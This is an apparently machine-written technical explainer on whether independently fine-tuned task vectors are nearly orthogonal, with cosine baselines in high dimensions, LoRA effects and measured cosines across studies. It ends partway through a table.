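# Are independently fine-tuned task vectors nearly orthogonal, and what do their angles say about combining edits?

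## Task vectors and the claim that right angles let them be added

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. Developers usually train a model once on broad data, which is expensive, and then fine-tune it by resuming training on a smaller dataset chosen for one purpose, such as reading traffic signs. The resulting change in the weights is called a task vector, and it is a list of numbers as long as the list of weights. Researchers add task vectors together to try to give one model several skills without training it again, and this often works quite well. Task vectors for different tasks tend to lie at nearly right angles to each other, and one popular explanation is that these angles keep the edits from interfering with each other.

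### Weights, task vectors and merging

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_A$ for its weights after fine-tuning on task A. The task vector is the difference, entry by entry:

$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$$

The term and the arithmetic come from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. To apply a task vector, one multiplies it by a number $\lambda$, the scaling coefficient, and adds it to the base weights, which gives $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_A$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is simply the fine-tuned model again, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the base model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model, an operation called negation. (A task vector is not a steering vector, which one adds to a network's internal activations while it runs. A task vector changes the weights themselves.)

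Merging means combining several trained networks into one by arithmetic on their weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast it with an ensemble, which keeps every network and pools their predictions, so that each answer costs as much as running all of them. A merged model costs the same to run as any one of its ingredients. The simplest recipe, task arithmetic, adds up the scaled task vectors:

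$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_A\tau_A + \lambda_B\tau_B + \dots$$

The fine-tuned models being combined must all start from the same base model because, as Song and Zheng explain, the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starts will generally have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes units that don't correspond to each other. Fine-tuning from a shared base largely keeps each unit in its role. In this literature, "independently fine-tuned" therefore means trained separately from the same base model.

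Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an update of the form $BA$, where $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank of the update is at most $r$, which is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. In the language model GPT-3, a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix has about 151 million entries, while at $r = 4$ the two thin matrices have 98,304 in total. This pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter. After training, one can add $BA$, times a fixed scale, to $W_0$, so an adapter has a task vector like any other fine-tune. The task vector is this scaled product in each adapted matrix and zero everywhere else. Comparisons between two adapters should use the product rather than the factors, because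 doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both factors but leaves the model unchanged.

To compare the directions of two task vectors, one flattens each into a single list and takes the cosine similarity, or cosine for short:

$$\cos(\tau_A, \tau_B) = \frac{\tau_A \cdot \tau_B}{\|\tau_A\|\,\|\tau_B\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at a right angle, or orthogonal.

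Suppose a model has three weights, with base values $(1,\, 2,\, -1)$. Fine-tuning on task A gives $(1.3,\, 2,\, -0.6)$ and fine-tuning on task B gives $(1.4,\, 2,\, -1.3)$, so the task vectors are $\tau_A = (0.3,\, 0,\, 0.4)$ and $\tau_B = (0.4,\, 0,\, -0.3)$. Each has length 0.5. Their inner product is $0.12 + 0 - 0.12 = 0$, so they are orthogonal. Adding both vectors to the base, each scaled by $\lambda = 1$, gives $(1.7,\, 2,\, -0.9)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is $(1.35,\, 2,\, -0.95)$, which is the average of the two fine-tuned models. A third task vector, $\tau_C = (0.3,\, 0.4,\, 0)$, has a cosine of $0.09/0.25 = 0.36$ with $\tau_A$, an angle of about 69 degrees.

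Orthogonal vectors can change the same weights. Here A and B both change the first and third weights, and they push the third in opposite directions. They are orthogonal because the products of their entries sum to zero. This guarantees that adding $\tau_B$ leaves the model exactly as far along A's direction as before, at 0.5, whereas adding $\tau_C$ moves it further, to 0.68. This is the intuition behind the geometric explanation. It is reasonable, but it concerns positions in weight space, and a network's outputs are not a simple function of how far its weights have moved in one direction.

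### What Ilharco and colleagues did in 2022

The claim about right angles goes back to a December 2022 paper by Ilharco and colleagues. They worked mainly with CLIP, a family of image models that classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight datasets: car models (Cars), textures (DTD), scenes (SUN397), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45). For each dataset, they trained the image model for 2,000 steps and kept the classification layer frozen, so every task vector had the same number of entries.

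They then added the vectors in pairs. Since some tasks are harder than others, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the specialist, the model fine-tuned on that task alone. On average, the pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. They also tried every subset of the eight vectors. With all eight available, the best merged model kept 91.2%, though the best sum often left some vectors out. A single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4% on the same scale.

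The scale makes these results look slightly better than they are, because the base model already has some ability on every task. Based on the published per-task accuracies, it scores about 69% on this scale for the largest CLIP model tested (ViT-L/14) and 55% for the weakest (ViT-B/32). A drop from 100 to 91.2 therefore removes between 20% and 29% of what fine-tuning had added, depending on which model is used as the reference. For pairs, the same calculation gives a loss of only 2% to 4%.

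Ilharco and colleagues also plot a curve that rises as more task vectors are added to the sum. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the curve rises because more tasks get covered, since it averages over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors were absent from the sum. The rise is therefore not evidence that vectors combine more cleanly as more are added. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues make a fairer comparison by averaging only over the tasks in each merge, and there the gap to the specialist models widens as the number of tasks grows.

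They scaled the whole sum by one shared coefficient $\lambda$, chosen on held-out data, and found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 came close to the best result in many cases, though the best value varied a good deal between merges. If the edits did not affect one another, $\lambda = 1$ would restore every specialist at full strength, and there would be no reason to go lower. Using a third or a half of each vector works better, which suggests that the vectors interfere with one another at full strength. Cosines don't measure this interference, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Every cosine is the same at $\lambda = 0.4$ as at $\lambda = 1$, even though the merged model's accuracy differs.

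The same researchers also downloaded six versions of T5, a text model, that other people had fine-tuned for jobs such as summarising news and answering questions. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average, with more variation than among the image models, and some pairs beat the specialists. In another experiment, they took T5 models fine-tuned on four language tasks and searched 427 public checkpoints for a task vector worth adding, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small, but a vector that improves a different task is affecting that task. A merge can therefore score well through helpful interaction, so a good score doesn't show that the vectors are independent.

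### Does the direction matter at all?

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether the direction of a task vector matters in negation, or whether subtracting any vector of the same size would have the same effect. They drew a random vector, rescaled it layer by layer to match the lengths in the real task vector, and subtracted each vector from the model separately. In each case they used the largest coefficient that preserved at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, a general image-recognition test.

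| Edit to the largest CLIP model | Accuracy on the task to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The first column averages over the eight tasks. Both edits lower ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but only the real task vector removes the skill. Similarly, subtracting the task vector of a GPT-2 text model fine-tuned on toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of equal size left it at 4.8%.

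So direction matters a good deal. The experiment provides less evidence on whether the angles between task vectors explain addition, because the paper reports the random-vector control only for negation. A matching control for addition would take a model fine-tuned on one task, add a random vector as long as a second task's vector, and measure how much accuracy drops. If the drop were about as small as with a real second task, pairwise addition would work mostly because these models tolerate changes of that size in general, rather than because of any special relation between tasks.

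They also found that a task vector computed partway through training quickly came to point the same way as the final one. When they added intermediate vectors for MNIST and EuroSAT, the merged model's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred training steps. The angle between two task vectors must therefore settle early too, since it depends only on their directions. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), offers a theoretical reason for this. Under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the task's loss fastest, and the first pass through the data dominates. On this account, the cosine between two task vectors compares the directions in which the two datasets first push the same base model.

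Changing the random seed made little difference to the merged models in five runs each on MNIST and EuroSAT. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) hurt the merged models faster than it hurt the individual specialists.

### The cosine plot and the word "speculate"

To understand why addition worked, Ilharco and colleagues plotted the cosine for each pair of the eight CLIP task vectors. Most pairs were close to orthogonal, but related tasks moved the weights in somewhat related directions. The largest cosines were among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which all involve recognising digits (in GTSRB, to read speed limits), and between EuroSAT and RESISC45, the two satellite datasets.

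The claim that right angles let task vectors be added cleanly rests on one sentence. In it, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* notes that most pairs lie near a right angle and "speculate[s] that this enables the combination of task vectors" by addition with little interference, where interference means that adding one edit changes what another does to the model's behaviour. The angles were measured, but their effect on addition is an acknowledged guess.

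Nothing else in the paper tests the guess. The researchers had a cosine and a merged model for each of the 28 pairs of tasks, but they did not check whether the pairs closest to a right angle merged best. They also did not vary the angle between two vectors while holding everything else fixed. MNIST and SVHN are one of the pairs with a high cosine, and applying the MNIST vector alone improves accuracy on SVHN. The researchers suggest that the similarity could help explain such gains. If so, departing from orthogonality can help, which is in tension with the guess.

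Their appendix also gives a competing explanation. Adding two task vectors at $\lambda = 0.5$ averages the weights of the two fine-tuned models. This approximates averaging their outputs if the network responds almost linearly to weight changes over the distance that fine-tuning covers, a condition that does not depend on the angle between the task vectors. The accuracy of merged pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the corresponding ensembles.

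Later papers tended to repeat the guess without calling it one. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) describes a lower cosine between task vectors as "crucial" for reducing interference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says Ilharco and colleagues observed that low cosine goes with reduced interference, but they never measured that association. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) stays closer to the original by calling the idea a hypothesis, and reports a test that it fails. Nadaf says more bluntly that the 2022 paper offers near-orthogonality as speculation and never tests it as a condition for addition, and that its headline measurements come from fully fine-tuned image classifiers, not from language models with LoRA adapters. That difference matters for anyone hoping to apply the idea to chat models.

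### Angle, independence and control

The popular explanation runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether independently fine-tuned task vectors are nearly orthogonal has to be measured, and the 2022 plot covers only eight image tasks and one family of models. Other models, other tasks and LoRA adapters need their own measurements. To judge whether a small cosine is meaningful, one also has to know what cosine to expect from two unrelated vectors.

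Two edits are independent if adding the second leaves the effect of the first on the model's behaviour unchanged. Independence is a property of the model's outputs, but the cosine is computed from weights, so it takes a further argument or experiment to show that orthogonal edits are independent. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that task arithmetic needs only weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. The cosine between two task vectors is also the same for every prompt, while how strongly they interfere depends on the prompt as well as on the pair, according to *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026).

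Ilharco and colleagues hardly tested whether adding task vectors gives compositional control, the ability to set several behaviours at once, each by its own coefficient, without one setting disturbing the others. Someone might, for example, want to make a model somewhat more cautious and much more concise. The edits would have to work together across a whole range of coefficients, not just at one well-chosen setting. Ilharco and colleagues used one shared coefficient for all the vectors in their sums, except in an experiment on recognising sketches and photographs. There they gave three vectors separate coefficients and searched a thousand combinations for the highest accuracy on a single target, gaining 0.7 percentage points over a shared coefficient. This did not test compositional control, which would need each coefficient to control a separate result.

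## What a cosine near zero means in millions of dimensions

Two unrelated lists of three numbers can easily have a cosine of 0.5, but if each list has fourteen million numbers, the cosine is almost never above 0.001. Task vectors have millions or billions of entries, so two unrelated ones should be nearly orthogonal, and a cosine near zero doesn't show that training kept the two tasks apart.

### The cosine of two random directions

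Pick two directions independently in a space of $D$ dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space changes no angles, so one can turn it until one of the directions lies along the first axis, or at the "north pole", as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, $u_1$. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

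$$\mathbb{E}[u_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{D}.$$

The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{D}$. For large $D$ the distribution is close to a normal curve, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces back to Borel. The average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

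$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi D}}.$$

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of the angle $\theta$ as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{D-2}$. In three dimensions, this makes every cosine from −1 to 1 equally likely, so the 0.36 between $\tau_A$ and $\tau_C$ in the earlier three-weight example is not unusual. As $D$ grows, the density shrinks towards zero at every angle except those very close to 90 degrees.

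Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, apply the formula to real adapters. They adapted 24 matrices of 768 × 768 entries in CLIP image models, so $D = 24 \times 768^2$, or about 14.2 million. The cosine between random vectors in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.00027 and an expected absolute value of 0.00021.

Suppose two such adapters have a cosine of 0.05. The angle between them is 87.1 degrees, which looks like a right angle on a plot, yet the cosine is almost 190 standard deviations from the value expected by chance. The two vectors certainly have something in common, but very little, because only 0.25% of one vector's squared length (the squared cosine, 0.0025) lies along the other.

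Even the largest cosine among many pairs of random directions is near zero. A thousand random directions in the same space form about half a million pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be about 0.0012, based on the limit Cai and colleagues derive for the closest pair.

### Updates that use only some of the dimensions

The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely, which surely isn't true of fine-tuning. If some weights barely move in any training run, or if all updates lie near a few common directions, two unrelated updates have less room to differ, so the cosine between them will be larger.

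To allow for this, suppose that unrelated updates average to zero, and let the matrix $\Sigma$ be their covariance, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The expected squared inner product of two independent updates is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and the expected squared length of each is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. If lengths don't vary much, the typical squared cosine is about

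$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

This $k$, called the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and $D$ when it is the same in every direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). The chance level is then $1/\sqrt{k}$ rather than $1/\sqrt{D}$.

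| Effective dimensions | Standard deviation at chance | A cosine of 0.05, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 14.2 million | 0.00027 | 188 |
| 8 billion | 0.00001 | about 4,500 |

With 1,000 effective dimensions, about one in nine unrelated pairs would have a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. A cosine of 0.05 can be overwhelming evidence that two task vectors are related or no evidence, depending on the number of effective dimensions, $k$.

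Low rank does not by itself make $k$ small. If two updates to a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix have random input and output directions, their expected squared cosine is $1/(d_{\text{out}} d_{\text{in}})$ whatever their ranks. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that for random rank-8 updates to the 224 adapted matrices of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Full-rank noise would give the same value.

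$k$ is lower when different updates favour the same directions, and there is evidence that they do. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small language models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and computer code. In the instruction update to one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction in each matrix held 4.2% of the squared length on average, against 0.6% in noise. The 16 strongest output directions of updates trained on different kinds of data had an overlap of 0.12 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions would give 0.02 to 0.04. So $k$ is smaller than $D$, but we can't tell from these overlaps how much smaller.

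Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, and report that a few directions per layer capture most of the variation among models with the same architecture. If so, $k$ could be far below $D$, but it's hard to get a value of $k$ from their analysis because they look for common directions along each side of a weight matrix separately, which leaves many combinations free. Sixteen common input directions and sixteen common output directions still allow 256 independent numbers per matrix, or 57,344 across 224 matrices. They also subtract an average from the weights first. A large average shared by all the updates would push every cosine above zero, and subtracting it would hide this.

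### Noise can hide a shared change

Two updates can contain exactly the same useful change and still be nearly orthogonal. Let $s$ be a signal that both contain, and let each add its own independent noise, $a$ or $b$, with nine times the squared length of $s$. The inner product of the two updates is

$$(s+a)\cdot(s+b) = \|s\|^2 + s\cdot b + a\cdot s + a\cdot b.$$

In millions of dimensions the last three terms are close to zero, for the reason given above, so the inner product is about $\|s\|^2$. Each update has a squared length of about $10\|s\|^2$, so the cosine is about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. If the noise doesn't affect what the model does, the two updates are in effect the same edit, and adding both at full strength applies it twice.

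High dimension does not make this cosine small. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) addresses the worry that cosines lose their meaning in large spaces because everything becomes orthogonal. Its simulation compared pairs of unrelated random vectors with pairs of noisy copies of one vector. As the number of dimensions grew, the cosine of the unrelated pairs fell quickly towards zero, but the cosine of the noisy copies did not. The noisy copies' cosine depends on the ratio of noise to signal, and extra dimensions only make it more stable. With 14.2 million dimensions, the cosine in the example would be 0.1, give or take 0.0003.

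This suggests a different yardstick from 1 for judging the cosine between two tasks. One can train on the same task twice with different random seeds and see how similar the results are. Say two runs on task A have a cosine of 0.1, two runs on task B also have a cosine of 0.1, and a run on A and a run on B have a cosine of 0.05. If the noise is independent between runs, the cosine between the underlying signals is

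$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1}} = 0.5,$$

which is an angle of 60 degrees. Reporting only the 0.05 would make two substantially related tasks look independent.

Cosines can also be misleadingly high when the vectors share a part that has nothing to do with how similar the tasks are. *ACLArena* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on four domains one after another. Measured from the original base model, each later task vector contains all the earlier training, and some cosines are as high as 0.57. Two stages of equal length at a right angle would already give 0.71 if measured this way. When each vector includes only what its own stage added, the absolute cosines are at most 0.004, and *ACLArena* concludes that each domain has an essentially independent direction. That conclusion may be too strong, because if every direction in the space of 8 billion weights were equally likely, a cosine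 of 0.004 would be over 300 standard deviations from zero.

### Why LoRA adapters can be orthogonal on the same task

LoRA's initialization is another reason for small cosines. The update is $BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts as a random Gaussian matrix (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*), so two adapters trained with different seeds normally start with unrelated $A$ matrices.

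Pulici and colleagues work out what would happen if both adapters received identical gradients. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, which is zero at the start because $B$ is zero, so $B$ moves first. If $A$ stays close to its starting value, plain gradient steps make $B$ proportional to $GA^\top$ and the update proportional to $GA^\top A$.

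The rows of a wide random matrix are almost orthogonal and of almost equal length. Apart from a constant factor, multiplying by $A^\top A$ therefore does nearly the same as a projection $P$ that discards everything outside $r$ randomly chosen input directions. On average, $P$ keeps a fraction $r/d_{\text{in}}$ of a vector's squared length. For two adapters with independent projections $P_1$ and $P_2$, this gives

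$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle GP_1, GP_2\rangle = \left(\frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}\right)^2\|G\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|GP_1\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|GP_2\|^2 = \frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}\|G\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets are the inner product of the two flattened matrices. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\cos \approx \frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}.$$

Two rank-8 adapters with 4,096 inputs that learn the same thing from the same data would have a cosine of $r/d_{\text{in}} = 8/4096 \approx 0.002$, or an angle of 89.9 degrees. If the tasks differ, the same calculation gives the cosine between their gradients times $r/d_{\text{in}}$, so a gradient cosine of 0.5 would become 0.001. Adapters for identical, related and unrelated tasks would therefore all look orthogonal.

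The general conclusion hardly depends on the gradients. *Retrofit* (2025) proves that the cosine of two updates tends to zero as $d_{\text{in}}$ grows if their $A$ matrices are random and independent and the rank grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. For any $B$, the proof bounds the cosine by roughly $r/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, or 0.125 in the rank-8 example.

In practice, training does change $A$. Pulici and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.0066 between adapters for different documents, nearly four times the 0.0018 that their argument gives when averaged over the model's matrices. The gap is far larger for the CLIP adapters, which have rank 16 and 768 inputs. The argument gives 0.02, but Watanabe and colleagues measured 0.424 between adapters that differ only in their random seed. Training evidently pulls separate $A$ matrices towards the same input directions, much more in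 some settings than in others. The value $r/d_{\text{in}}$ is therefore a reference point rather than a prediction, and a LoRA cosine near it is not evidence that two tasks are different.

### What an exact right angle guarantees

Some useful facts do follow when task vectors are exactly orthogonal. All the cross terms disappear from the squared length of a weighted sum, so the squared lengths add:

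$$\|\lambda_1\tau_1 + \dots + \lambda_T\tau_T\|^2 = \lambda_1^2\|\tau_1\|^2 + \dots + \lambda_T^2\|\tau_T\|^2.$$

One can also recover each coefficient from the combined update $\delta$ by projecting it onto the corresponding task vector:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\delta\cdot\tau_i}{\|\tau_i\|^2}.$$

When task vectors are orthogonal, changing the coefficient of one doesn't change the combined edit's projection onto any of the others. In this limited sense, they can be adjusted separately.

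If $T$ orthogonal vectors of equal length are added with equal coefficients, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with the sum. For eight task vectors that is 0.35, so the merged update points about 69 degrees away from each of them. With all coefficients at 1, the merged model is also 2.8 times as far from the base model as any individual fine-tuned model. This distance may be part of the reason Ilharco and colleagues got better results with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5, and it would be a factor even if the task vectors were exactly orthogonal.

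Nearly orthogonal vectors only approximately have these properties, and the approximation gets worse as the number of vectors grows. If every pair of $T$ equal-length vectors has cosine $c$, and every coefficient is 1, projection gives a reading of $1 + (T-1)c$ instead of 1. With eight vectors and a cosine of 0.05, or an angle of about 87 degrees, the reading is 1.35, an error of 35%. With 100 vectors at the same cosine, it is almost 6.

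None of this shows whether the model still works after the addition, as an experiment by Altaf demonstrates. He took the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and added a random matrix to each attention and feed-forward matrix, scaled to the length of the real fine-tuning update. Random vectors with this many dimensions are effectively orthogonal to the real update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. Ilharco and colleagues did not include a control for addition. Altaf's experiment is close to one, but he did not add a second task's vector of equal length for comparison.

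### Different meanings of "orthogonal"

Researchers also use "orthogonal" for stricter conditions than a cosine of 0 between flattened vectors. For two updates $U$ and $V$ to the same weight matrix, the flattened cosine is 0 when the products of matching entries add up to 0. The updates have disjoint coordinates when no entry is non-zero in both, so every product is 0. They have separate input directions when $UV^\top = 0$, meaning the parts of the input they respond to are at right angles. They have separate output directions when $U^\top V = 0$, meaning the changes they make to the layer's output are always at right angles. Each of these three conditions implies a flattened cosine of 0, but a flattened cosine of 0 doesn't guarantee any of them.

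Small matrices show the difference. If $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$ are column vectors, the matrix $e_2e_1^\top$ copies the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate.

| Pair of updates | Cosine | Coordinates | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_1^\top$ | 0 | disjoint | same | separate |
| $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_1e_2^\top$ | 0 | disjoint | separate | same |
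| $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_2^\top$ | 0 | disjoint | separate | separate |
| $e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$ and $e_1e_1^\top - e_2e_2^\top$ | 0 | same | same | same |

Two orthogonal edits can cancel each other even if they have no weight in common. For example, $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_1^\top$ change different weights and affect different outputs, but given an input $(x_1, x_2)$, both depend only on $x_1$, so any input that activates one also activates the other. If the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, one edit raises the result by $x_1$, the other lowers it by $x_1$, and together they leave it unchanged.

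The two updates in the last row of the table make the same change to the output on the input $(1, 0)$ and opposite changes on $(0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0 because it weights all input directions equally, but real inputs to a layer are not spread out evenly. If most inputs were close to $(1, 0)$, these two orthogonal updates would be nearly interchangeable.

This is why Pulici and colleagues report subspace overlap alongside the cosine. They take the $r$ output directions that each adapter uses in a matrix and measure how much the two sets overlap, from 0 to 1. In their model, random sets would have an average overlap of 0.051. The adapters' overlap was 0.155, three times as much, even though their mean cosine was only 0.0066. Two updates can use some of the same output directions and still have a cosine near 0 if they respond to different inputs or combine those directions differently.

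They also point out that their mean cosine weights every matrix equally, while the cosine of the flattened model gives more weight to matrices with larger updates. Suppose one matrix out of 224 holds 90% of each task vector's squared length and has a cosine of 0.5, and the other 223 have cosines of 0. The mean over matrices is then 0.002, but the cosine of the flattened vectors is 0.45.

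## Angles measured between fine-tuned models

Researchers have measured cosines between task vectors in both language and image models. In the studies below that report numbers, pairs trained separately from one base model on different tasks have cosines from about 0.004 to 0.13, or angles of 89.8 to 82.6 degrees. The description "nearly orthogonal" has therefore held up fairly well since 2022. But the cosines are far above chance, and they depend on several things besides how related the tasks are.

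### The measurements

Two of the studies cover full fine-tuning of language models. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B to play games such as Taboo, in which one player gives clues and another guesses the word. They made 15 specialists, each trained on 585 transcripts for one role in one of nine games. Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, trained the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English classification tests such as judging grammar and detecting paraphrases. They also compared four existing fine-tunes of the text model T5-Base.

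The table puts these beside the studies from earlier sections. The chance level is the standard deviation when every direction is equally likely.

| Study | Model and updates compared | Training | Cosine taken over | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | CLIP, eight image tasks | Full | Whole model | Mostly close to 0 | not given |
| Touayouch and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven GLUE tasks | Full | Whole model | Typically close to 0 | 0.00004 |
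| Touayouch and colleagues | T5-Base, four language tasks | Full | Whole model | Typically close to 0 | not given |
| Momentè and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, five pairs of game roles | Full | Whole model | 0.020 to 0.129 | 0.00002 |
| Pulici and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 150 documents | LoRA | Each matrix, then averaged | 0.0066 (0.004 to 0.013) | 0.00002 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | CLIP, same task, different base models | LoRA | All adapted matrices | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
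| Watanabe and colleagues | CLIP, same task and base, different seeds | LoRA | All adapted matrices | 0.424 | 0.0003 |
| *ACLArena* | Qwen3-8B, successive stages measured from the first base | Full | Whole model | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.00001 |
| *ACLArena* | Qwen3-8B, each stage's own increment | Full | Whole model | At most 0.004 | 0.00001 |

Touayouch and colleagues treat low cosines as common knowledge, and infer from the low cosines they measured that the tasks are "sufficiently disentangled" to merge well. Their merging results cast doubt on this. Plain averaging of two GLUE models kept roughly 90% of the individual models' performance, but averaging all seven kept only 61%. Tuning the coefficients separately for each layer and task raised the seven-model figure to 93%. Both seven-model merges used the same task vectors, and therefore had the same cosines, so low cosines alone did not make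 the models easy to merge.

### Base model, seed and training method

The cosine can depend heavily on the base model. Watanabe and colleagues trained an adapter on each of eight image tasks for each of seven CLIP image models, which shared an architecture but were pretrained separately. For a given task, adapters for different base models had an average absolute cosine of 0.0013, compared with 0.424 for adapters that differed only in their random seed. A likely reason is that separately pretrained networks have their units in unrelated orders, which is also why merging normally requires a shared base.

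Every comparison used the same task, so the 0.0013 is not evidence that different tasks have different directions. Testing that would require the cosine between task vectors for two different tasks on the same base model, to compare with the 0.424 for repeated runs, but Watanabe and colleagues do not report a cosine between tasks.

To test whether these nearly orthogonal adapters interfere, they added up the seven adapters for a task and applied the same sum to every base model. Average accuracy was 90.06%, against 90.34% when each model had only its own adapter and 59.85% with no adapter. When they left out a model's own adapter, the other six together raised its accuracy by just 0.06 percentage points on average.

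Watanabe and colleagues don't think the near-right angles alone explain this lack of interference. They also trained one adapter jointly on all seven base models, and it reached 89.34%, so the models evidently don't need seven different updates. The cosines may be small partly because the adapters were trained separately, and it remains unclear why each model responds so little to the others' adapters.

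The training method probably matters too. The cosines between dialogue-game specialists are 3 to 20 times the average between document adapters. Full fine-tuning has no random $A$ matrix to restrict each run to different input directions, so it should produce larger cosines than LoRA. But the two studies also differ in model, tasks and averaging, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of LoRA. Touayouch and colleagues warn that their merging results, which come from full fine-tuning, may not carry over to LoRA.

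### Shared directions behind small cosines

Momentè and colleagues report subspace overlap as well as cosine, and the two measures give quite different impressions. For each feed-forward matrix, they took the five strongest input directions of each update and measured how much the two sets overlap. The average overlap was 0.406 between the two roles of one game and 0.239 between different games, while random directions would give 0.0015. The same-game average was higher at all 96 places they checked.

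Even specialists for different games therefore respond to many of the same input directions. The cosine between their updates can still be small, partly because it is calculated from the whole update, while the overlap is calculated from only the five strongest directions in each matrix. In full fine-tuning, those directions may account for only a modest share of the update's squared length.

These overlaps are not directly comparable with the 0.155 that Pulici and colleagues found for document adapters. They measured output directions rather than input directions, and their formula takes a square root, while the formula behind these overlaps does not. Without the root, 0.155 becomes about 0.024. On that scale, the document adapters overlap far less than the game specialists do, though still more than random updates would.

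### Training in sequence

*ACLArena* shows how much the choice of starting point can change a cosine. The study trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. Each stage started from the weights that the previous one had produced. Subtracting the original base from each of the four resulting models gives these cosines:

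| | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
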